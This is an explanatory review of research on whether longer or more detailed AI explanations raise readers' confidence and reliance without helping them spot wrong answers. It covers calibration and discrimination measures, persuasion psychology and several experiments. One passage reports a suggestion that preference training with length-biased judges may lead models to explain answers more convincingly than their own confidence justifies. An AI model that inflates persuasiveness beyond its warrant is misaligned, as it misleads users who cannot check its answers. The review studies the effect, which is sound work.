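# Answer length and explanation detail as cues to AI confidence

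## How readers judge an answer they cannot check

People often ask AI systems questions because they do not know the answer, so they find it hard to check the reply and must judge it mostly by its text. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction have studied whether readers trust a long or detailed answer more than a brief one, and whether the detail helps them notice when the system is wrong. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

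In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, explain its answer to a physics question at several lengths. In the question, a moving 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. Which of these do the two carts share immediately afterwards: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum? The model chose option A, velocity, which is correct. One explanation is an eight-word statement that the model is sure of option A. Another includes the same statement but is nearly 140 words long.

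Some of the extra 130 words do not support the answer. The long version defines velocity as a vector quantity, which is true but has no bearing on whether the carts have the same velocity. It also cites conservation of momentum, which determines how fast the joined carts move but not whether they move together. The answer is supported by two other remarks, that the carts stick, so they must have the same velocity, and that their masses differ, so their kinetic energies and momenta cannot match. A reader who can follow those two remarks has good reason to become more confident. To other readers, the explanation is just fluent physics, and GPT-3.5 also wrote explanations for its wrong answers, which made up 45% of the multiple-choice set.

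### Confidence, explanation and reliance

*Reader confidence* is how probable a reader thinks it is, judging from the text, that the AI's answer is correct. *Model confidence* is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D as its next piece of text and rescaled them to add up to one. For short trivia answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Users don't normally see either of these model probabilities. A model can also state its confidence in words ("I'm 70% sure"), but *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that the underlying probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than such statements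 do.

An *explanation* is the supporting text that comes with an answer. It doesn't necessarily show how the model reached that answer. In the cart example it could hardly do so, because a second prompt asked for the justification after the model had already picked its letter. A *reasoning trace* is the text a model generates while working towards an answer. Products may show users the full trace, a summary or none of it.

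*Length* is the number of words in a text. *Elaboration* is how far the text develops its answer with steps, definitions, examples and background. *Informational content* is the content that bears on whether the answer is right, and *padding* is extra wording that adds none. The long cart explanation is fairly elaborate, but its informational content would fit in two sentences. Experimenters can change length with a single instruction to the model, but it is much harder to keep the informational content constant while doing so.

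*Reliance* means adopting the AI's answer. *Overreliance* means adopting it when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses the terms this way. Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where a person starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. This isolates the AI's influence but excludes anyone who had no answer to begin with, so the broader definition suits readers who cannot check the answer. People may also rely on an answer without being confident in it. For example, someone who gives an answer a 40% chance of being right may still adopt it because they have no better one.

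### Two ways for confidence to be good

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. If a reader says "75%" about many answers and three quarters of them turn out right, the reader is well calibrated at that level. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

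To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort all N ratings into M bins of equal width, such as 0–20% and 20–40%. For each bin B_m, they take the absolute gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were correct. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the ratings. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Because the gaps are absolute, an ECE above zero can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture.

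*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and it can be excellent even when calibration is poor. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a methods paper about people's confidence in their own judgements, describes an invented test-taker who is right 60% of the time, rates every correct answer at 90% and rates every error at 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is high, at 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, yet the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If the test-taker rated every answer at 60%, the ECE would be zero, but the ratings would not help a reader tell which answers were correct.

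The common measure of discrimination is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC stands for "area under the curve," and the curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted as the rating required for acceptance changes. Steyvers and Peters report an AUC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5's model confidence on a set of multiple-choice questions.

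People often choose round numbers, so many pairs have equal ratings, and the result depends on whether a tie counts as half a success or as none. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows a small dataset that yields 0.364 if ties count as none and 0.604 if they count as half. Most statistical software counts them as half. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts them as none, so a reader who rated everything at 70% would score 0, not 0.5. However, they also describe 0.5 as the chance level, which fits counting ties as half. The example below counts ties as half.

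### Ten answers and two readers

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised readers' confidence. This can happen in two different ways, which hypothetical numbers can illustrate.

Ann and Ben each read ten answers from a model, five right and five wrong, and accept any answer they rate at 60% or more. They give identical ratings when the answers are short. Both then read the same answers with long explanations. Ann raises every rating by 20 points. Ben also raises every rating, but he raises his ratings of the right answers far more.

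| | Ratings of the right answers (%) | Ratings of the wrong answers (%) | Average (%) | Accepted | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, short answers | 70, 60, 55, 45, 40 | 65, 50, 45, 35, 30 | 49.5 | 2 right, 1 wrong | 0.70 | 0.135 |
| Ann, long answers | 90, 80, 75, 65, 60 | 85, 70, 65, 55, 50 | 69.5 | 5 right, 3 wrong | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Ben, long answers | 95, 90, 90, 85, 70 | 75, 55, 50, 45, 40 | 69.5 | 5 right, 1 wrong | 0.96 | 0.275 |

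Their average confidence rises by the same amount, but only Ben has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ann's change is an *acceptance shift*, meaning she accepts answers more readily whether they are right or wrong. The order of her ratings stays the same, so her AUC does too.

A study that recorded only average confidence could not distinguish Ann from Ben, and counting the answers they accepted would not work much better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that researchers typically measure reliance on advice as acceptance. That measure would show only that both readers rely more than before, Ann on eight answers and Ben on six.

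With bins 20 points wide, Ben has the worst expected calibration error in the table (last column), mainly because he still gives 40% to 55% to four answers that are all wrong. Ten ratings are far too few for a stable estimate, but a reader can become better informed and worse calibrated at the same time. Ben's error is also easier to correct than Ann's, because anyone who knew his habits could convert his ratings into accurate probabilities. Subtracting 20 points from Ann's ratings would only return them to where they started.

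Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, has a number for each of these changes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive a recommendation from an AI. Their hit rate H is how often people follow correct advice, and their false-alarm rate F is how often they follow incorrect advice. Then

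$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where z converts a proportion into a score on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means a greater general readiness to accept, so in these terms an acceptance shift is a fall in c with no change in d′.

Real readers can also err towards caution. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where a person's first judgement clashed with the AI's, across ten datasets ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4, which means people were weak at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a c of about 0.6, which means they were reluctant to switch. Unlike the reader who knows no physics, though, these people had their own judgement to fall back on.

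### How often the model is wrong

Half of the answers that Ann and Ben read were wrong. Suppose instead that the model is right 95% of the time, and that each reader accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Per hundred answers, they now accept:

| | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both, short answers | 20 right, 10 wrong | 38 right, 1 wrong |
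| Ann, long answers | 50 right, 30 wrong | 95 right, 3 wrong |
| Ben, long answers | 50 right, 10 wrong | 95 right, 1 wrong |

With the weaker model, Ann's shift leads her to accept 30 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones, or 1.5 right answers for each wrong one. With the stronger model, she accepts 57 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones, or 28.5 to one. Her shift therefore helps overall with the stronger model unless accepting a wrong answer does more than 28.5 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. It surely helps in a pub quiz, but it may not when the answer is a drug dose.

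*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking AI work as signal detection. Under its rule, a checker should change a statement only when the evidence of an error is strong enough. The required strength is the ratio of true statements to false ones, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes in changing a true statement to the stakes in missing a false one. When the stakes are equal, the required strength is 1 for a model that is right half the time and 19 for a model that is right 95% of the time. Berger and colleagues similarly find that when the AI is more accurate than the person, taking more of its advice improves decisions, even for people who are poor at telling good advice from bad. In the hotel-review data, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people would have done better by deferring more often.

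AUC doesn't reflect any of this. Ann scores 0.70 with either model, because AUC compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, a review of software that predicts the effects of genetic variants, lists this insensitivity as one of AUC's useful properties. It helps when comparing readers, but it also means that AUC can't be used to estimate harm.

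The arithmetic doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. A better model's remaining mistakes may be subtler, in which case Ben would accept a larger share of its wrong answers. Also, a reader who accepts everything from an accurate model gets good results without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* classes that as compliance with the system, not as appropriate reliance. Such a reader has no protection when the questions are ones the model handles badly.

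Error rates in experiments also tend to be higher than in ordinary use, sometimes by design. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which meant including many hard ones. A small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 85% of a 5,000-question trivia sample correctly, but only 63% of the 336 questions that participants saw. A given increase in acceptance would therefore let through more than twice as many wrong answers on this subset as on an equal number of questions from the full sample. Discrimination also depends somewhat on which questions are selected, as the model's own AUC was 0.85 on the full sample and 0.78 on the subset.

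Readers' judgements can also affect future answers because developers train models on them. In *preference training*, people or other AI systems compare answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually first use the choices to train a separate *reward model*, which can score any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the judges have a *length bias*, a tendency to favour longer text more than its content warrants, the reward model can learn that bias too. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that such training may be one reason why models explain their answers more convincingly than their own confidence justifies.

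## Why length could work as a cue: theory and earlier psychology

When a longer explanation makes a reader more confident, the reader may be applying a rule of thumb, finding the detail satisfying, or guessing, perhaps sensibly, that someone who can write a lot about an answer probably knows it. Psychologists studied the first two for decades before chatbots existed, mostly with students reading texts by human writers. Whether the guess is sensible depends on how likely it is that someone who writes a long answer knows the subject.

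### Rules of thumb

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished two ways of judging a persuasive message. In *systematic processing*, readers check whether the arguments support the conclusion. In *heuristic processing*, they judge the message by an easily noticed cue, using a simple rule learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right". This saves effort, but it leads readers to accept some conclusions, and reject others, that they would have judged differently on a careful reading. Chaiken expected people to make the effort when being right matters to them, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) stress that they also need the knowledge and time to do so. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may care a great deal about being right and still have only heuristics to rely on.

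Chaiken's own experiment suggests that length does not work as such a rule, though the evidence is thin. Students read an interview in which a university administrator gave either two or six arguments for a change, such as a switch to trimesters. Some students expected to discuss the topic later, so they had a reason to think about it. Six arguments moved their opinions by about 3.0 points on a 15-point scale, and two moved them by about 1.3. Among the other students, the figures were about 2.3 and 1.5, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Chaiken had predicted this pattern because she counted the number of arguments as content, which only careful readers take in. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two groups' responses to the number of arguments (p = 0.24).

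Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued in 1984 that the number of arguments can affect persuasion either through the arguments themselves or as a surrounding cue. They had already proposed these two routes to persuasion, a division much like Chaiken's, in Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. In the 1984 experiment, undergraduates read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for making students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. To vary personal involvement, the experimenters told some students that the exam would start the next year and others that it would start in ten years, after they had left. The students then rated the proposal on nine-point scales such as good–bad.

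Students who would never face the exam liked the proposal more after nine arguments than after three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students who might have to take it liked the proposal more after nine strong arguments than after three, but less after nine weak ones than after three. Catapano gives the usual interpretation in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, which is that the uninvolved students followed a rule that more is better, while the involved ones read the arguments. If that carries over to AI answers, adding weak reasons to an answer should put off a reader who is paying attention and able to judge them.

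The number of arguments does not always have an effect. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes an experiment that also compared nine arguments with three, this time of moderate quality, and raised involvement by letting students vote on their own final exam questions. The number of arguments made no significant difference at either level of involvement. One suggested reason is that simply mentioning a final exam made all the students diligent.

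Nine arguments also contain more information than three, so these experiments cannot isolate length. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closer to doing so. They wrote long and short versions of the same three arguments against environmental preservation, with essentially the same information in both. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones 71 to 83, and students in a pretest rated the versions as similarly strong. A week or two before the main session, the researchers had asked 120 students to list facts they believed about preservation and things they had done about it. They used the length of each list as a measure of how much relevant information the student could recall.

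Among students who listed fewer than four items, the long version moved opinions further than the short one, by 1.3 points on a 15-point scale when the arguments were strong and by about 1.7 when they were weak. Among students who listed more than six, the difference was less than 0.2 points. This result is probably the closest precedent for a reader who cannot check an AI's answer. However, each combination of conditions had only 8 to 14 students, and the overall test of whether length's effect depended on knowledge was not significant (p < 0.17). The students also rated the speaker as slightly more expert when the message was long, but did not rate the arguments as more valid.

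### The appeal of detail

Other psychologists have asked people to rate explanations without trying to change their opinions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people favoured longer or more detailed explanations. A participant interviewed for that paper similarly said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it".

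In the best-known experiments, researchers add irrelevant neuroscience to explanations. Weisberg and others reported in 2008 that people found explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, even if the brain facts had no bearing on the logic. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor list three later papers that replicated this, two of them from other laboratories. But a sentence about the brain also makes an explanation longer, so the added length might have caused the effect. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) separated the effects of length and neuroscience in a study of 322 participants, and found that each independently made explanations more satisfying. When another 255 people compared good and bad explanations directly, they generally picked the good one.

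Participants rated how satisfying an explanation was, which differs from reader confidence because someone can enjoy an explanation of a fact without becoming surer that the fact is true. The direct comparisons are mildly encouraging, since people could tell good explanations from bad ones when they saw them side by side, but a chatbot user typically sees one explanation at a time.

In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, giving an empty reason for a small request worked about as well as giving a real one, but it made no difference for a larger request. An experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a university copying machine. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason (the experimenter was in a rush), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to the bare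 request, 93% agreed after the empty reason and 94% after the real one. When the experimenter had twenty pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed after the real one.

People often cite the five-page result alone as proof that the word "because" works by itself, but it rests on about fifteen people per condition, so the jump from 60% to 93% amounts to about five people. Valerie Folkes partly replicated the experiment in 1985 and found that people did pay attention to the reason, agreeing less often when it was within the asker's control. Letting someone use a copier first is also a favour, which people can do without believing that anything is true. The twenty-page result may be more useful here because it resembles Petty and Cacioppo's finding that content counts once people have something at stake. Researchers have since tested empty explanations on users of AI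 systems.

### Length as evidence

Wood and colleagues suggested that people might learn a rule like "length implies strength" from experience, since strong messages may tend to be longer and more detailed than weak ones. If so, the rule is reasonable. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) challenged the division into two kinds of processing. They argued that cues and arguments are both evidence for a conclusion, and that people reason from both in the same way.

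Bayes' rule gives the amount by which length should change a reader's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{long})}{P(\text{incorrect}\mid\text{long})}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})}\times\frac{P(\text{long}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{long}\mid\text{incorrect})}$$

Length counts in favour of an answer when the last fraction is greater than 1, which means that correct answers are long more often than incorrect ones. Suppose that 60% of a source's answers are correct, and that 60% of the correct answers are long but only 40% of the incorrect ones are. The odds that an answer is correct start at 1.5. A long answer multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which gives 2.25, or a probability of 69%. A short answer multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, which gives even odds, or a probability of 50%.

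Lower confidence in the short answers offsets higher confidence in the long ones, so the average stays at 60%. A reader who uses length properly therefore can't become more confident in every answer. If a company changed its chatbot so that every answer was long, the fraction would be 1 and the reader should go back to 60% confidence in each one.

A reader who learned the rule from one source may keep using it with another. The table shows results for a reader who always gives long answers a 69% chance of being correct and short answers a 50% chance, while the real relationship between length and accuracy changes. The source is still right 60% of the time. AUC, which measures discrimination, again counts ties as half.

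| | Share of long answers that are correct | Share of short answers that are correct | Reader's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of correct and 40% of incorrect answers are long | 69% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 50% of both are long | 60% | 60% | 0.50 |
| 40% of correct and 60% of incorrect answers are long | 50% | 69% | 0.40 |

The rule is a weak guide even in the top row. It is useless in the middle row, which describes an experiment where the length of each explanation is chosen at random. If readers in such an experiment trust the long explanations more, they are using length as a cue and it is misleading them there. This wouldn't show that the rule serves them badly in ordinary life, because that depends on how length and accuracy are related in the answers they normally get.

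Length also matters less to a reader who understands the content. A reader who follows the two sound points in the cart explanation, that the carts stick and that their masses differ, learns almost nothing more from the other hundred or so words. The Bayesian account therefore predicts Wood and colleagues' finding that length sways people who know little about the topic. Their experiment can't show whether those students were being lazy or making the best use of the information they had.

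### What effort has to do with it

Among human writers, correct answers might be longer partly because a detailed answer takes more work for someone who doesn't know the subject. An accountant can explain a tax rule in ten minutes, while a bluffer might need an hour to produce something equally detailed and coherent, and each invented detail is another chance to get caught. If being believed is worth half an hour's work to each of them, only the accountant will write the long version, so readers can infer knowledge from length. Economists call this signalling. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, education signals ability because able people find it easier to acquire.

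Length works as a signal only if the long version takes one writer more effort than the other. It would not distinguish them if the long version took both an hour, because neither would write it, or if it took both ten seconds, because both would. A language model is close to the ten-second case. Another hundred words take it very little computation, and about the same amount whether its answer is right or wrong. A user can also ask for more detail, and then the length reflects the request. Catapano mentions the time and money a human persuader spends on extra arguments, and a chatbot's operator avoids most of that.

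This weakens one reason for trusting long answers, but it doesn't show that length is uninformative. A model's answers might be longer when they are right, or when they are wrong, because of how developers trained the model or which questions are hard for it. Only measurements of actual outputs can show whether length and accuracy are related.

### Where the accounts disagree

Padding can test these accounts because it adds words without adding information. If readers follow a rule that more is better, any padding they don't recognise as such should raise their confidence. If they like detail, technical-sounding padding should work better than plain repetition, as it did with neuroscience. On the Bayesian account, the effect depends on where readers think the words came from. If an experimenter told them that a coin toss had decided the length of each explanation, readers who were drawing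 an inference from length should ignore it, while those relying on habit or a taste for detail would probably still respond to it.

Varying readers' motivation to check an answer would only partly separate the accounts. Paying people for accuracy should make them read more carefully, and if they can judge the content, both Chaiken's theory and the Bayesian account predict that length will matter less. If they can't judge it, Chaiken's theory predicts that they will rely on heuristics however much they care, and the Bayesian account implies that they should keep using any cue that works. A taste for detail might persist despite payment even in readers who can judge the content, which would distinguish it from the other two accounts.

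Confidence may not keep rising as text gets very long, because extra arguments can also make a writer seem biased. Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala showed 369 people a social media post that gave either three or nine arguments for a brand of iced coffee. Nine arguments made the writer seem more expert but also more biased, and people were no more interested in trying the coffee. In another experiment, posting just two restaurant reviews was enough to make a person seem both more expert and more biased, on a site where 84% of participants expected only one. The suspicion of bias may be weaker for chatbots, because people may expect much longer text from them and may not suspect them of having anything to sell.

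The effect of length may also level off early. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people screen job candidates with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When participants had a relevant rating that the AI lacked, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw one line and 81.7% if they saw three. The researchers note that this conflicts with persuasion research, which predicts that more elaborate arguments persuade more. The result looks more like that of the copying machine experiment, where having a reason mattered more than what the reason said, although the AI's reasoning did have content.

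Telling readers which answers were wrong should separate the accounts most clearly. A reader who treats length as evidence should stop doing so after learning that long answers are wrong as often as short ones, and should trust long answers less if they are wrong more often. Heuristics also come from experience, so they should change too, though perhaps more slowly if people apply them without thinking. A taste for detail could stay the same, so readers might still enjoy long answers but no longer believe them more than short ones.

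Suppose an ideal learner knows that either the top or the bottom row of the table is true but has no idea which. Even this learner would need an average of about 37 answers, each marked right or wrong, to reach odds of 20 to 1. Chen and colleagues gave their participants no such feedback between decisions, and people who ask a chatbot about things they can't check seldom get it either.

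## Experiments that vary how long the explanation is

To test whether length changes what readers believe, an experimenter can prepare explanations of several lengths for the same answer and randomly assign one to each reader. Because every reader gets the same question and answer, an easier question or a better answer can't explain why readers of the longer version are more confident. Steyvers and colleagues did this with explanations from three models, and confidence rose with each increase in length. Chen and colleagues found that one paragraph of reasoning swayed people about as much as three. In a third experiment, people caught errors best in text of medium length. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the lengths each team compared and the tasks it gave readers.

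### From 9 words to about 90

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States through an online platform. Of these, 122 read only the models' default explanations, and the other 179 read explanations that varied in length. Of the 179, 60 saw multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5, 60 saw multiple-choice answers from PaLM 2 (a Google model from 2023), and 59 saw short trivia answers from the small version of GPT-4o. Each person read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct.

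The researchers used nine kinds of explanation, one for each combination of three lengths and three levels of certainty. To vary certainty, they told the model to mention that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". For long explanations the prompt set no limit, and for short ones it asked for as few words as possible. The shortest kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The median lengths, in words, were:

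| | Statement only | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 9 | 34 | 115 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 9 | 24 | 64 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 9 | 24 | 95 |

No participant saw the same question twice, but across participants each question appeared about equally often with each kind of explanation. An easy question was therefore about as likely to come with a nine-word statement as with a long paragraph.

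The researchers report their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if length makes a difference as if it makes none, and the researchers count anything above 10 as strong evidence. With the three models pooled, the factor was 25 for the hypothesis that long explanations raise confidence more than short ones, and above 100 for the hypothesis that short explanations raise it more than the bare statement. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect, so these results don't show that the first twenty words of reasons raised confidence more than the next sixty.

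Wording also affected confidence, and more consistently. Confidence was higher with "somewhat sure" than with "not sure", and higher still with "sure", with Bayes factors above 100 for each model.

The longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, where 0.5 is chance. The Bayes factor for that difference was 0.23, so the data were about four times as probable if the true values were equal as if they differed. Readers who saw only the bare statement had little to go on but their own knowledge, because the experimenters had assigned the certainty wording regardless of whether the answer was right. Apparently a hundred words of reasons gave readers nothing more to work with, though they should have. These readers resemble Ann, whose ratings went up for right and wrong answers alike.

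The design probably lowered both AUCs. If "I am sure" is as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one, readers who respond to it will change their ratings for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so their ratings will be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The 122 people who read default explanations did a little better, with average AUCs of about 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM 2 and 0.59 for the small GPT-4o. The models' own confidence had AUCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. So the models' confidence contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and the default explanations conveyed little of it. Readers' AUCs were higher when the researchers kept only the ratings where the certainty wording matched the model's confidence.

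The long and short versions also differed in content, because the model wrote each from a separate prompt. For the cart question, the short "sure" explanation contains the false claim that velocity is conserved in collisions, while the long one gives the correct reasons. The short "not sure" explanation ends with a flat statement that the correct answer is D. Readers who trusted the long versions more may sometimes have been responding to flaws like these in the short ones.

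Most of the participants were not experts and could add little knowledge of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to choose an answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. The researchers found no evidence that people who thought they knew a topic well were better at judging GPT-3.5's answers about it (their AUC was 0.600, against 0.579 for the others). A physicist reading about the carts would probably respond differently, but the experiment included too few experts to show how.

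The models are also old, and many of the questions were hard for them. PaLM 2 got only half of its set right. Readers of the default explanations overestimated the accuracy of both PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29 and 0.26, so a further rise in confidence would have made them overestimate it more. With a more accurate current model, the same rise might bring readers' confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy.

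### One reason or three

Chen and colleagues had 752 participants act as hiring managers. Each participant first studied ten past hiring decisions. For each new candidate, they made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Each correct decision, initial or final, earned 7.5 cents. For the first twenty candidates, the participant and the AI had the same two scores from 1 to 5, one for education and one for experience. For the next twenty, the participant also had a score for personality fit. The researchers designed the task so that this score counted more than either of the others, and they told participants that the AI didn't have it.

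A third of the participants saw no reasoning, a third saw a brief version and a third an extensive one. The extensive version gave three reasons for the same recommendation, each in its own paragraph, and the brief version kept only the first. In the published example, the candidate scores 1 for education and 3 for experience. The first reason is that the company had rejected someone with the same experience and much more education. The second is that it had hired people with so little education only when they had the highest experience score, and the third is the general pattern of rejections. The brief text has about 60 words and the extensive one about 180.

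| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When people had the extra information, the first paragraph of reasoning raised their agreement with the AI by 4 points, and the next two added only 0.4. This additional agreement was mostly bad because the AI lacked the most important score. Having that score improved accuracy less for people who saw reasoning, partly because the reasoning had already made their earlier decisions slightly more accurate, which left less room for improvement.

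The experiment rules out a large effect of the additional paragraphs, but not a small one. Each group made about 5,000 decisions with the extra information. Treating every decision as independent, which overstates the precision, gives the 0.4-point gap a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. Tripling the text could therefore have added nearly half as much again as the first paragraph did. In the first half of the experiment, agreement rose by 1.3 points with brief reasoning and by a further 0.7 with extensive reasoning. Only the extensive group differed significantly from the no-reasoning group (p = 0.005, against p = 0.053 for the brief group). A reader who saw only those figures might well conclude that length has a small, fairly steady effect.

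Participants may also not have read the additional paragraphs. To mimic a chatbot, the researchers displayed the text word by word at 20 words per second, and participants had to wait for it to finish before deciding. At that speed, 180 words would have appeared in nine seconds, but most people would have needed most of a minute to read them. Participants could keep reading after the text stopped, but they had forty candidates to get through, and every paragraph referred to the same ten past decisions. If many of them read only the first reason, the brief and extensive versions were nearly the same treatment.

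Agreement is also an imprecise measure here because it includes every case in which the participant had already reached the AI's decision alone, leaving the reasoning nothing to change. When the AI gave no reasoning, 88.7% of final decisions still matched its own, which left little room for an explanation of any length to raise the figure.

### Catching errors in short, medium and long text

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, directly tested whether people notice mistakes. In their study, 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and logistics reviewed ChatGPT's answers to 15 items adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, a long-established critical thinking test that employers use in hiring. One item asks whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption. Each answer, generated with GPT-5, gave a step-by-step analysis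 and a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether it was correct.

Eight of the outputs were correct. The researchers made the other seven wrong by changing the final conclusion and leaving the reasoning before it as it was. The outputs ranged from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70, and the researchers sorted them by length into a short, a medium and a long third. Their statistical model gives these estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

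| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a wrong output as wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Accepted a correct output | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

With short text, people accepted about 75% of the wrong outputs and 72% of the correct ones, so they could not tell them apart. The signal detection measure d′ is about −0.1 for short text, 1.0 for medium and 0.3 for long. Length seems to change people's ability to tell right from wrong here, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found that it made people more confident without affecting that ability.

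Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length text gives people enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them. They had predicted an advantage for medium length, partly because an earlier study of AI-assisted note-taking found that people learned most with an intermediate amount of help. This makes the result somewhat more credible than if they had only noticed the pattern afterwards.

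Still, the intervals are wide. A rough calculation that treats the three groups as independent gives p ≈ 0.02 for the difference between short and medium text and p ≈ 0.07 for the difference between medium and long. So the evidence that people catch fewer errors once text gets too long is weaker than the evidence for a difference between short and medium text. The intervals are also only approximate, because the statistical model allows for differences between questions but not between people.

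The grouping of items is a bigger problem. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations for the same question, but in this experiment each question came with one output of one length. Only seven outputs were wrong, so each third by length contained two or three of them on average. If the medium third happened to include an especially obvious error, detection would be highest there even if length had no effect. Friedman and colleagues say that their model accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. It treats those differences as random variation, which widens the intervals, but two or three questions per group are too few to tell whether the medium ones were simply easier. They recommend that future studies set the lengths deliberately, for example at 50, 100 and 150 words, and keep the information the same.

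The errors were also unusual because the reasoning supported one conclusion and the output then stated the opposite, so a careful reader could catch the mistake without knowing anything about the subject. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". When GPT-3.5 gave a wrong answer to a physics question, its explanation generally supported that answer, so readers had fewer clues to the error. Length could matter more for spotting contradictions, because a very short analysis gives the reader little to compare with the conclusion and a long one is harder to keep in mind. A length that helps readers spot contradictions might not help them with explanations that are wrong but consistent.

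### Does the effect level off?

Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, tested whether the effect of length levels off. Participants chose between routes with advice from an AI that explained its advice in Japanese. In the first experiment, explanations of 100 or 300 characters raised both trust and acceptance of the advice compared with no explanation, but the two lengths did not differ significantly. In the second, they added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted the advice more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, with no differences among 100, 300 and 1,000.

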